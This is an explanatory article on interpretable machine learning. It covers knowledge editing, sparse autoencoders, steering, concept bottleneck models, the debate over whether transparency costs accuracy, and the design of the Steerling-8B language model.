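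They also compared weight editing with a method that stores new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones and adds them to the question, leaving the model unchanged. The table shows scores out of 100 for a model trained to reason step by step, after a series of edits.

| Method | Edited facts | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions | Questions that build on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
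| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Looking up text | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The paper defines the column for unrelated questions as the percentage of answers that stay the same, so the unedited model should score 100. Its score of 15.5 suggests that the column shows the percentage of correct answers instead. In that case AlphaEdit lost about half of the model's correct answers, which is bad but much better than its score of 8 out of 100 implies.

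Looking up text did better in every column, and anyone can read, correct or delete a stored sentence. Each answer takes longer, because the model has to process more text. The method also works better for correcting facts than habits, since adding a sentence to a database will not stop an image network from responding to a scanner tag.

An edited model may pass the usual checks and still have changed in ways they miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) used a cautious version of LoRA to make 1,000 edits to a language model. The model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam stayed at 62.75 percent, but it became worse at deciding which documents to trust about facts nobody had edited. When a search returned correct, outdated and deliberately misleading documents together, its accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent. Random weight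 changes of about the same size had almost no effect on a related measure of this judgment.

The test was deliberately hard and based on 174 facts, and the size of the effect varied threefold on a second model. People who use these tools may care more that exam scores fell to the level of guessing in three of the five combinations of model and method, even though every edit still counted as a success. Anand ran all three with published settings. An editor who checks only the edited facts can therefore miss this damage.

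### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

An opaque network would be easier to correct if one internal number represented only the scanner tag. Single units rarely do this, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more features than it has units, each as a direction in the space of its activations, and that any one input activates only a few of these features.

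Sparse autoencoders, which De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts for an image model, are meant to recover those directions. Suppose an x-ray produces the activations $x = (2.2,\, 1.6)$, and the autoencoder splits them into a sum of two learned directions, each multiplied by its strength: $2 \times (0.6,\, 0.8) + 1 \times (1,\, 0)$. If the first direction stands for the tag and the second for a narrowed joint space, an editor can subtract the first part and pass $(1,\, 0)$ to the rest of the network. Doing this for every input makes the correction last and requires no new training data.

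*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) describes such a correction to a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. In the classifier's training data, profession and gender always went together. The researchers found the features that most affected its output, read the passages that activated them, and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then relied much less on gender and became more accurate on biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession. This comes close to deleting a concept from a gray-box model. Someone who understands the task can recognize an irrelevant feature without needing such biographies.

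The method depends on accurate descriptions of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while the fourth found 43 percent. The first three still reproduced 71 percent of the variation in the data because they had found the most frequent features.

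The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The table shows typical scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a feature's description when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
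| Recognizing a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might involve changing the country a model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city. The tie with near-random directions is surprising, but those directions were partly learned. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6 at right angles to it. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, and the score for reproducing activations fell to 0.58.

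Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests are too weak to show whether an autoencoder has found real features, but say they don't reject the method itself. Their results don't refute the biography experiment, where the classifier's behavior on new data confirmed the correction. But they mean that an editor shouldn't trust a feature labeled "scanner tag" just because its description scores well. The hospital would have to switch the feature off and check that the model now makes the same prediction for a knee with and without a tag, and that its other predictions haven't changed.

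### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value suppresses the property. A simple way to find $v$ is to average the activations for examples with the property, average those for examples without it, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages are $(3,\, 1)$ for polite replies and $(1,\, 2)$ for rude ones, $v$ is $(2,\, -1)$. An editor can turn steering off at any time, since the weights stay the same. But a large $\alpha$ can push the activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, which may make the output incoherent.

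In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering language models in *AxBench*. Asking for the desired property in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive. For a model that follows instructions, a written request is often the best correction to try first. It takes very little effort, but the model may not always comply. Guide Labs instead trained its model Steerling-8B with named directions, so that an editor doesn't have to search for them afterwards.

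### Correcting one prediction through a probe

A doctor using an opaque network may also want to correct a single case. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this possible with a probe, which they train on a small set of images with concept labels. When the doctor enters corrected concept values $c'$, the program looks for new activations $z'$ that are close to the original $z$ but from which the probe $q$ reads the corrected values:

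$$\min_{z'} \; \lambda L_C\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two sets of activations, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the probe's reading must match the correction. The later layers then compute a new answer from $z'$. Suppose the probe's score for bone spurs is $0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2$, with positive scores meaning "present", and an x-ray gives $z = (2,\, 1)$ and a score of 2. If the doctor sees no spurs and the target score is −1, the nearest activations with that score are $(0.2,\, -1.4)$.

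The edit does nothing if the later layers don't use that direction. This happened with chest x-rays, where correcting the concepts had no useful effect on ordinary networks. Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the later layers to give the right answer when they receive corrected activations. The networks then responded to corrections better than a concept bottleneck model did. Even without corrections, their AUC was slightly higher, at 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

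The chest x-ray task makes corrections look unusually powerful. The network classified whether an x-ray showed any finding at all, and the concepts were the individual findings from the radiologist's report, so a doctor who marks one finding as present has nearly given the answer. The comparison between models is still fair because they all received the same help.

In experiments with artificial data, when the concept list contained everything relevant, the bottleneck model responded to corrections much better than an untuned network, and fine-tuning the network roughly closed the gap. When the list was incomplete, the opaque networks did better. Designers add side channels to bottleneck models because of this same weakness. But a fine-tuned network still doesn't show how much each concept contributed to an answer, so the doctor can correct it but can't predict the effect.

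### Correcting a readable copy

A lasting correction can also be made through a concept model. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the classes an image network most often confuses, then trains a small linear concept model to imitate the network's predictions for those classes. The concepts are phrases from a language model, and CLIP matches them to the image regions the network responds to.

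Using labeled images, the program calculates which concepts lower the score of the right class or raise the score of a wrong one. It sets the weights of the worst concepts to zero in a copy of the network. It then trains the original network to imitate the copy on the confused classes and to reproduce its own earlier predictions on the rest. In one case, the network mistook a sword lily for a bougainvillea. After the program removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", the network classified the photo correctly. Neither plant has a spadix, the fleshy spike found in arum lilies, so the phrase probably stood for something that looks like one.

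The largest gain was 2.64 percentage points, from 80.92 to 83.56 percent on a set of everyday photos. Gains averaged about one point for each type of network. Xiong and colleagues also removed concepts at random in six comparisons. Removing the concepts they had chosen raised accuracy by 0.72 points on average, compared with 0.30 for random ones, so roughly two fifths of the gain didn't depend on finding the right concepts. Some of the gain may come from the extra round of training.

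The copy also became less accurate when it had to cover all the classes, and the gains shrank as its accuracy fell. Nobody reviewed the deletions before they took effect, although a person could. An expert who removed a shortcut such as the scanner tag might achieve more than a program looking for average accuracy, but the experiment didn't test that.

### When an opaque network is just as easy to correct

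If the hospital already knows about the tag and can produce x-rays with and without it, fine-tuning an ordinary network is a good solution. It may work better than deleting a concept, because the whole network can adapt. A concept model also has no advantage when the fault lies in its detector. For a language model with outdated facts, supplying the right text is simpler than editing any weights.

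The gray-box model is easier to correct when nobody knows the fault in advance, or when the hospital has no x-rays that separate the tag from severe arthritis. A doctor can notice the tag's weight and calculate what removing it will do. An editor using a sparse autoencoder can try something similar, but must first establish that the feature is real and then measure the effect of the edit. With fine-tuning, the editor can't calculate the effect beforehand, so each correction needs broad testing, including tests of abilities that seem unrelated to it.

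This advantage disappears if the tag isn't on the concept list, leaks into other values or reaches the output through a side channel. The evidence is also uneven, because researchers have put language models through thousands of edits, while the gray-box experiments mostly changed a few weights in image classifiers. Setting one weight in a linear label predictor to zero can't change the others, so a long series of such edits should be safer. But nobody in these studies tried a thousand corrections on a gray-box model. Over that many corrections, detectors would also need updating and side channels could gradually come to determine the output.

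## What transparency costs in accuracy

A model that people can easily correct is of little use if it makes far more mistakes than an opaque one. Many researchers think transparent models are normally less accurate. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman, who developed the random forest, called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma and wrote that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." DARPA, the research agency of the US military, later published a chart in which methods become less accurate as they become easier to explain.

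### Rudin's reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that the DARPA chart isn't based on any data and has no units on either axis. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests. When such data is well prepared, she writes, deep networks and large ensembles of trees are often no more accurate than much simpler models. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some transparency into image models without losing accuracy.

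One of Rudin's examples is predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a rule list that an algorithm learned from data in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of right and wrong predictions are similar to those of COMPAS.

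This evidence is weaker than it looks, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. Experts designed it without machine learning, and she thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The example therefore doesn't compare three rules with a large learned model. She also cites more relevant studies, in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted new arrests about equally well.

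*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician Hand that simple models often reach more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. The remaining difference can still matter. If guessing is wrong half the time and a complex model is wrong 10 percent of the time, a simple model that achieves 90 percent of that improvement is wrong 14 percent of the time, so it makes 40 percent more mistakes than the complex model.

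Part of the dispute is about what counts as simple. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that Breiman was thinking of linear models and of trees built by CART, his own algorithm from 1984. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. She replies that the B is a grade for CART, which uses rules of thumb to choose its tests and never optimizes the whole tree. Newer algorithms look for the tree that minimizes

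$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

where the leaves are the tree's endings. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point. Her own idea of a simple model is one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That includes some generalized additive models, which are much more flexible than linear ones.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

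Rudin's explanation for the missing trade-off starts from another of Breiman's observations. For many datasets, very different models predict about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models that come close to the best one:

$$R(\theta) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \,\}$$

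Here $F$ is the class of models considered, such as all trees with up to ten leaves. $L$ is the error on the training data, $f^*$ is the best model in the class, and $\theta$ is a tolerance, perhaps one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the Rashomon set. If 50 of 1,000 candidate trees have an error within one percentage point of the best tree's, the ratio is 0.05.

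Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model, because simple functions can often closely approximate complicated ones. For example, suppose the best model is the curve $y = x + 0.08x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the set includes every function that stays within 0.01 of it. The straight line $y = 1.08x - 0.01$ is never more than 0.01 away from the curve, so it belongs to the set.

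If the set contains several such neighborhoods that don't overlap, each includes a different simple model. Designers may then be able to choose one with other good properties, such as relying on features they trust or never predicting lower risk as blood pressure rises.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why large Rashomon sets might be common. Noise means that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Suppose rule A predicts every patient's true condition, and a simpler rule B is right for 95 percent. If chance flips 30 percent of the recorded outcomes, A matches the records 70 percent of the time and B 68 percent, so the gap shrinks from five points to two. In a test on 200 patients, the rules would disagree on about ten, and A would match the record for about seven of those, an advantage that could easily be luck.

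The paper argues that noise in the data leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes the measured error vary more, so models trained on one sample do worse on new data. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models. A larger share of that class is close to its best member, because the switch removes bad models much faster than good ones. This share is called the Rashomon ratio, and when it is large, an even simpler class is likely to contain a good model too. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, the paper proves directly that adding noise to the inputs raises the ratio.

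### Where the argument stops

This reasoning gives a reason to expect an equally accurate simple model only when outcomes are noisy and a simple class can imitate the complex one. Rudin says the effect may be weaker for problems without noise, and she counts computer vision and language among them. A photo of a chair always shows a chair, so its label doesn't vary by chance. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the general case, in which a complicated function produces the labels without noise, so a simpler function gets some cases wrong.

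Some image tasks do have noisy labels. For example, radiologists disagree when grading knee X-rays. But the other condition fails there, because no short formula over the brightness of thousands of pixels can match a network that recognizes bone spurs. A concept model avoids this problem by leaving the step from pixels to concepts opaque. Its label predictor then works on a few meaningful values, the kind of data Rudin had in mind. This fits Koh and colleagues' finding that a linear label predictor did about as well as a small network on knee X-rays.

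Even when a simple, accurate model exists, it can be slow to find. Billa and colleagues report that methods that explicitly search for small models take significantly longer to train. A short model can still depend on a scanner tag, and models in a Rashomon set, which have similar average errors on one dataset, can disagree about individual patients and perform very differently at another hospital.

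### Tables of data

Researchers have tested Rudin's claim most thoroughly on tabular data, with one row per case and one column per feature. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with linear models, decision trees and five opaque methods on 20 datasets. The opaque methods included random forests, neural networks and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The additive models achieved competitive accuracy. Billa and colleagues call the study strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but note that it left out other transparent methods. The sample of 20 datasets is also small.

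In a later paper, *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model with one curve for each feature and one surface for each pair of features, and compared it with other methods on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods on the 100 datasets where the task was to predict a number, and 7th of 32 on the 200 where the task was to choose a class. They hadn't tuned it for each dataset, which might improve its results. Its advantage over a plain neural network varied across datasets about as much as the advantages of the leading tree ensembles and networks did.

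These are strong results for an additive model, but including pairs of features makes it harder to read. With 30 features, it has 30 curves and up to 435 surfaces, one for each pair. Leaving out the pairs lowered accuracy on every dataset the researchers tried, while adding groups of three didn't seem to help much. Some surfaces also have peaks and dips where there is no data, which a reader could mistake for real patterns.

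Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how well their model predicts unfamiliar cases. They used a search program to remove a region of each dataset that was hard to predict from the rest, then trained the models only on what remained. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the answers that a model explains. On 18 of 22 datasets, $R^2$ dropped less for the additive model than for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. The average difference was 0.25, but two datasets account for most of it, and the median was about 0.12. A smaller drop doesn't prove higher accuracy, since a model with a lower initial $R^2$ has less room to drop. Still, a smooth curve can continue sensibly across a gap in the data, whereas a tree's prediction stays flat there.

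*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do badly when the answer depends on many features in combination. For example, a machine might fail exactly when an odd number of its three switches are on. Knowing the positions of any two switches doesn't help to predict a failure, so a model that adds up the effects of single switches and pairs has nothing to learn. A decision tree with eight leaves gets every case right and is easy to read. A poor result for one transparent method therefore doesn't mean the task needs a black box.

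It is hard to know in advance which transparent method will do well. Billa and colleagues ran sixteen of them on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression were usually best, and the properties of a dataset helped predict which method would do best on it. For yes-or-no tasks, they found no stable ranking and no reliable way to choose a method. Anyone who tries only one transparent method on such a task may therefore overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model. The study included no opaque models, so it can't measure that loss.

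### Sorting variable stars

An astronomy study from July 2026 appears to measure how much each restriction reduces accuracy. Variable stars change in brightness, for example because they pulsate or because a companion passes in front of them. The Gaia space telescope has recorded 12.4 million variable sources. A random forest sorted about 10 million of them into 25 types, but its output included no explanation of individual classifications. Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, took the 3,000 brightest sources from each of six classes and described each source with 12 named quantities, including the period over which the brightness repeats, the size of the change, the color, and several ratios that describe the shape of the repeating brightness curve.

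| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 99.81 |
| Random forest | 99.79 |
| Concept model, four numbers per concept | 99.12 |
| Concept embedding model | 97.13 |
| Ordinary network | 95.84 |
| "Hard" concept model | 94.41 |
| Logistic regression | 91.7 |
| Concept model with linear label predictor | 90.67 |

Hard concepts appear to lower accuracy by 1.4 points compared with an ordinary network, and a linear label predictor appears to lower it by another 3.7. Yin also describes the 5.4 points between XGBoost and the hard model as the accuracy given up to guarantee that predictions depend only on named quantities.

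However, every model in the table received only the same 12 quantities. There is no detector, and "hard" means only that each concept enters as a single number, not rounded to 0 or 1. The ordinary network differs from the hard model mainly in size, with twice as many units in each middle layer. XGBoost can also use only the named quantities, so the guarantee covers it too. Both XGBoost and the hard model combine the quantities in ways a person can't follow. The 5.4 points seem to show how much better tree ensembles did than a small network without extensive tuning, and probably reveal little about transparency.

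The linear label predictor is restrictive because it replaces an opaque calculation with 72 weights. But logistic regression, which also has one weight per concept and class, was right 91.7 percent of the time, so linearity probably lowers accuracy by closer to 2.7 percentage points than 3.7.

In the 99.12 percent model, a small network turns each concept's value into four numbers, using only that value. The network can't add information from outside the concepts, so the hard model must have lost accuracy because of its form and training. An additive model, which also transforms each input separately, would have been the obvious transparent model to compare with XGBoost, but Yin didn't test one.

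The catalog lacks the curve-shape ratios for three of the six classes, and the study filled the gaps with typical values, which partly reveal the class. Replacing these with random values lowered the hard model's accuracy by 1.1 points. Trees may have gained more from this flaw, since a tree can isolate an exact value with two tests.

The gap also depends on the mix of stars. In the full catalog, over 90 percent of the sources in these six classes belong to two types that the hard model classifies well. When the classes are weighted by their share of the catalog, the hard model's F1 score is 98.2 percent, only 1.6 points below XGBoost's.

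Yin did train one true gray box. Its detector estimates the concepts from measurements of brightness over time, along with the period, color and average brightness. The model was right 92.9 percent of the time on a smaller set of 2,500 sources. The study reports no ordinary network trained on the same measurements, so the concept layer's effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Images and the cap on concepts

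Photos don't come with a table of meaningful values, and concept models for images are usually somewhat less accurate than opaque networks. This is true even of De Santis and colleagues' model, which takes its concepts from the trained network itself. De Santis says in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (March 2026) that "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours." The gap can't come from people choosing concepts without knowing what the network uses, because people didn't choose these concepts. Some information is probably lost when a language model names the network's features and labels images with them. The model can also use at most five concepts for each prediction.

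Before training any model, a designer can calculate part of the accuracy lost by using a concept list. Suppose 100 knees have exactly the same yes-or-no concept values, and 70 are severe and 30 mild. A model that receives only those values must give all 100 the same answer, so it gets at least 30 wrong. The sum of these minimum errors over every combination of values is the lowest error any label predictor could reach with that list, given correct yes-or-no values.

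The limit of five concepts makes explanations short, and it also makes comparisons between concept models fairer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a measure that Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2024, the number of effective concepts. For a linear label predictor with $K$ classes, where $w_{yj}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $y$, it is the average number of concepts with a weight other than zero:

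$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{y} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[w_{yj} \neq 0]$$

A model with 200 bird species and 1,000 such weights has a score of 5. Researchers can then compare the accuracy of models with the same score.

Without a limit on how many concepts each class may use, a longer list of concepts can give higher accuracy because more numbers preserve more of the original network, whatever the concepts are called. Random concepts can replace a layer completely, but generally only if the label predictor can use as many of them as there are directions in which the layer varies. A limit of five concepts per class is usually too low for this, so each concept has to be informative by itself.

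The cap doesn't prevent leakage within the five values. Margeloiu and colleagues found that a single leaky concept predicted a knee's grade nearly as well as all ten. The score is also an average, so some classes can use twenty concepts if others use one or two.

At a score of five, the multimodal model averaged 71.08 percent accuracy over four sets of images, 2.48 points more than the strongest earlier concept model. The paper's summary gives a much larger improvement of 23.28 percent over "existing methods", so the size of the improvement depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. The model was 3.94 points less accurate than CLIP, the network it is built on, when trained for the dataset in question. Without that training it was 9.84 points less accurate, perhaps because it then had to use a general list of concepts not chosen for those classes.

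### The same network and equal tuning

Comparing the concept model with CLIP is informative because both contain the same network. When the underlying networks differ, they may explain more of the difference in accuracy than the concept layer does. For example, Koh and colleagues' joint model for birds was about nine points more accurate than Galliamov and colleagues' on the same photos. This difference is larger than most of the gaps between concept models and black boxes, so figures from separate papers are a poor basis for estimating how much accuracy is lost through transparency.

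Both models also need equal tuning, meaning the same effort to find good settings, such as model size and training length. Researchers have an incentive to work harder on the method they propose. Rudin recalls papers full of tiny improvements that everyone distrusted, because the researchers might have prepared the data slightly differently for some methods or repeated a run until they got the result they wanted. A comparison can also be unfair to transparent models, for example if it compares CART with a modern deep network.

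A small drop in accuracy can multiply the number of mistakes. On the variable stars, the hard model made about 29 times as many mistakes as XGBoost, although its accuracy was only 5.4 points lower. A fall in accuracy from 75 to 70 percent is nearly as large in points but raises the number of mistakes by only a fifth.

In her 2018 paper, Rudin suggests requiring organizations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least make someone run the comparison, but a company that sells a black box has little reason to tune the transparent model well, so an outside group would need to check the result.

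### Accuracy after people have corrected the faults

All of these figures come from fixed datasets. Rudin argues that such comparisons miss a main benefit of transparency, because analysts who understand a model can find errors in the data, correct them and train again. Her example is a project to predict failures such as manhole fires in New York City's power grid. The records included typed trouble tickets and accounts of electrical cables from the 1890s. On one version of the data, the algorithms' results were within 1 percent of one another. But power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team repair the data and discard false assumptions. This improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were small and readable.

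The example is one researcher's account of one project, and she doesn't give the size of the improvement there. Once the data are clean, anyone can train a black box on them too, so a hospital could use a transparent model to find the faults in the data and a black box for the final predictions, if it turned out to be more accurate.

A fault can also raise a model's score on a fixed test, as with the asthma patients. Rudin describes a real case much like the scanner tag, in which Zech and colleagues noticed that their network was using the word "portable" printed on x-rays. Correcting this would probably lower the network's measured accuracy on test x-rays from the same hospital.

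Corrections don't always make up for a model's lower initial accuracy. Yin examined 157 stars that the hard model had misclassified in a test set of 2,700. Changing one or two unusual concept values fixed 58 of them. The new values were averages for the star's true class. An astronomer wouldn't know that class and would have to take new measurements instead. Even with all 58 fixed, the model would be right 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for XGBoost without corrections.

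The version with a detector responded less well to correction. Adding noise to its concept values lowered accuracy from 92.9 to 52.7 percent, and replacing them all with the true values raised it only to 68.5 percent. This recovers about 39 percent of the lost accuracy. Yin reports 73.7 percent, but that is 68.5 as a percentage of 92.9. The label predictor had learned to use the detector's values, which differ from the true ones, so it doesn't work as well with correct values.

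The models also classified stars from another survey, OGLE, which measures brightness through different filters. The hard model was right 17.5 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and the random forest 43.8 percent. After training on 60 percent of the OGLE data, the random forest reached 96.3 percent and the hard model 53.3 percent. Comparing the concept values from the two surveys showed which quantities had shifted most. But an astronomer could also make this comparison for the random forest, which uses the same quantities as inputs.

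## Language models designed to be interpretable

Models for tables or photos usually output one answer from a short list, such as a grade from 0 to 3 or one of 200 bird species. A language model outputs a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, each selected from a vocabulary of around 100,000.

No short list of concepts determines the next word. If a sentence begins "She put all her savings into", the concepts "investing" and "informal" still leave many possible next words. The right one also depends on grammar, the earlier text and facts about the world. A linear label predictor using the 112 bird attributes would need about 11 million weights for a vocabulary of this size but still couldn't write a sentence.

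Text is also harder to correct. Changing a concept value in an x-ray affects one grade, but each token a language model writes becomes input for the next, so a small early change can alter everything after it. Ordinary text also lacks concept labels, whereas radiologists had already graded the knee x-rays.

### Naming a few topics or removing most connections

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) adds a concept layer to language models for narrow tasks. For news articles, the concepts are topics, such as sport and business. A few topic values can't determine the next word, so the layer also contains many unnamed units. During training, a small classifier is trained to predict the topic from the unnamed units, while the model is trained to make the classifier fail. This pushes information about the topic into the named values, where a person can read and change it.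 The unnamed units still carry nearly everything else that affects the choice of words. Guide Labs considers such concept lists far too narrow for a model that learns from web pages, code and scientific papers.

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI took a different approach in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others, and they named no concepts in advance. For a given task, they then searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could follow each step. Some units detect a quotation mark and tell single from double, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end of the text.

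These sets of units were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. But a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable ordinary one. The researchers also explained only how the models perform simple tasks.

### How Steerling-8B scores a word

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a much larger attempt, with about 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens of training text. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B fills in blanks, working through the text in blocks of 64 tokens. It learned to do this by predicting hidden tokens in its training text.

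The main part of the model is a transformer, the usual network for language, with 32 layers. For each position in the text, the last layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, $h$. An ordinary model would compute a score for each token $y$ directly from $h$, using a list of weights $W_y$. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

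Here $k_i$ is the value of a known concept, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is a vector the model has learned for it. The known concepts have names. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for unknown concepts, which the model finds by itself and which have no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, each token's score is the sum of three contributions:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

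The model has 33,732 known and 101,196 unknown concepts. Its final version uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

Suppose, in an invented example with two-number vectors, that the hidden state is $(3,\, 1)$ and the weights for the token "stocks" are $(2,\, 1)$, so the token's score is 7. The only active known concept is "investing", which has the value 0.8 and the vector $(1,\, 0.5)$. The known part is then $(0.8,\, 0.4)$ and contributes 2 to the score. If the unknown part is $(1.5,\, 0.5)$, it contributes 3.5, and the residual $(0.7,\, 0.1)$ contributes the other 1.5.

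The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. If the known part were the random vector $(-2,\, 4)$, it would contribute 0, the residual would contribute 3.5, and the score would still be 7. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts matter. Deleting "investing" lowers the score to 5 only if the editor keeps the residual at its old value. If the program recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would offset the deletion and the score would stay at 7.

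Guide Labs also offers explanations that don't involve concepts. The model learns a vector for a blank, and one tool estimates how much a word in the prompt mattered by moving gradually from the blank's vector to the word's and measuring how the score changes. Guide Labs writes that training covered the states along this path, but the model saw only words and blanks in training, not mixtures of the two. Another tool searches 11 billion training passages for those most similar to the output. Guide Labs notes that these passages didn't necessarily cause the output.

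### Where the 33,732 concepts came from

To build the concept list, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. The language model Mistral Small attached tags such as "fishing techniques" to each passage, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that Mistral Small rated as incoherent. Mistral Small then named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". The total includes about 125 labels from separate lists, covering tone, demographic groups and safety-related content.

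A smaller model learned to assign the concepts and labeled the whole training text. Mistral Small rated how present the assigned concepts were in sample passages, on a scale where 1 means absent, 3 moderately present and 5 central to the passage. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50. The smaller model's labels, the kind Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94 on new passages.

Mistral Small rated some of its own output, but people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

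Guide Labs also tested whether people recognize the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, it gave annotators the words that are unusually common in passages with that label. The measure for a word $w$ and a concept $c$ is

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "dividend" makes up 0.2 percent of the words in passages about investing and 0.01 percent of all words, its lift is 20. Annotators judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55 percent of the responses and found them incoherent in 17 percent. For 34 of the concepts, annotators rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names by other annotators and at most 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts.

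This is good evidence that the names describe the labeled passages. But the study compared names with text, so it doesn't show that the values inside Steerling-8B respond to what the names describe.

### What training rewards

Training minimizes a sum of four losses, which had equal weight in the main run:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{indep}}$$

The text loss penalizes wrong predictions of hidden tokens. The concept loss compares the concept values with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, while the model computes a value $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at each token $t$. The program therefore calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once:

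$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

For a three-token passage with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$. The loss is the cross-entropy between this number and the label, and every concept without a label counts as absent.

The reconstruction loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$, trains the unknown concepts to capture what the labeled ones leave out. It is the average of $\|\hat{u} - (h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}})\|^2$, where $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ is the known part computed from the labels. The independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts so that they don't encode the same information. It detects only linear relationships, so the two parts could still share information in nonlinear ways.

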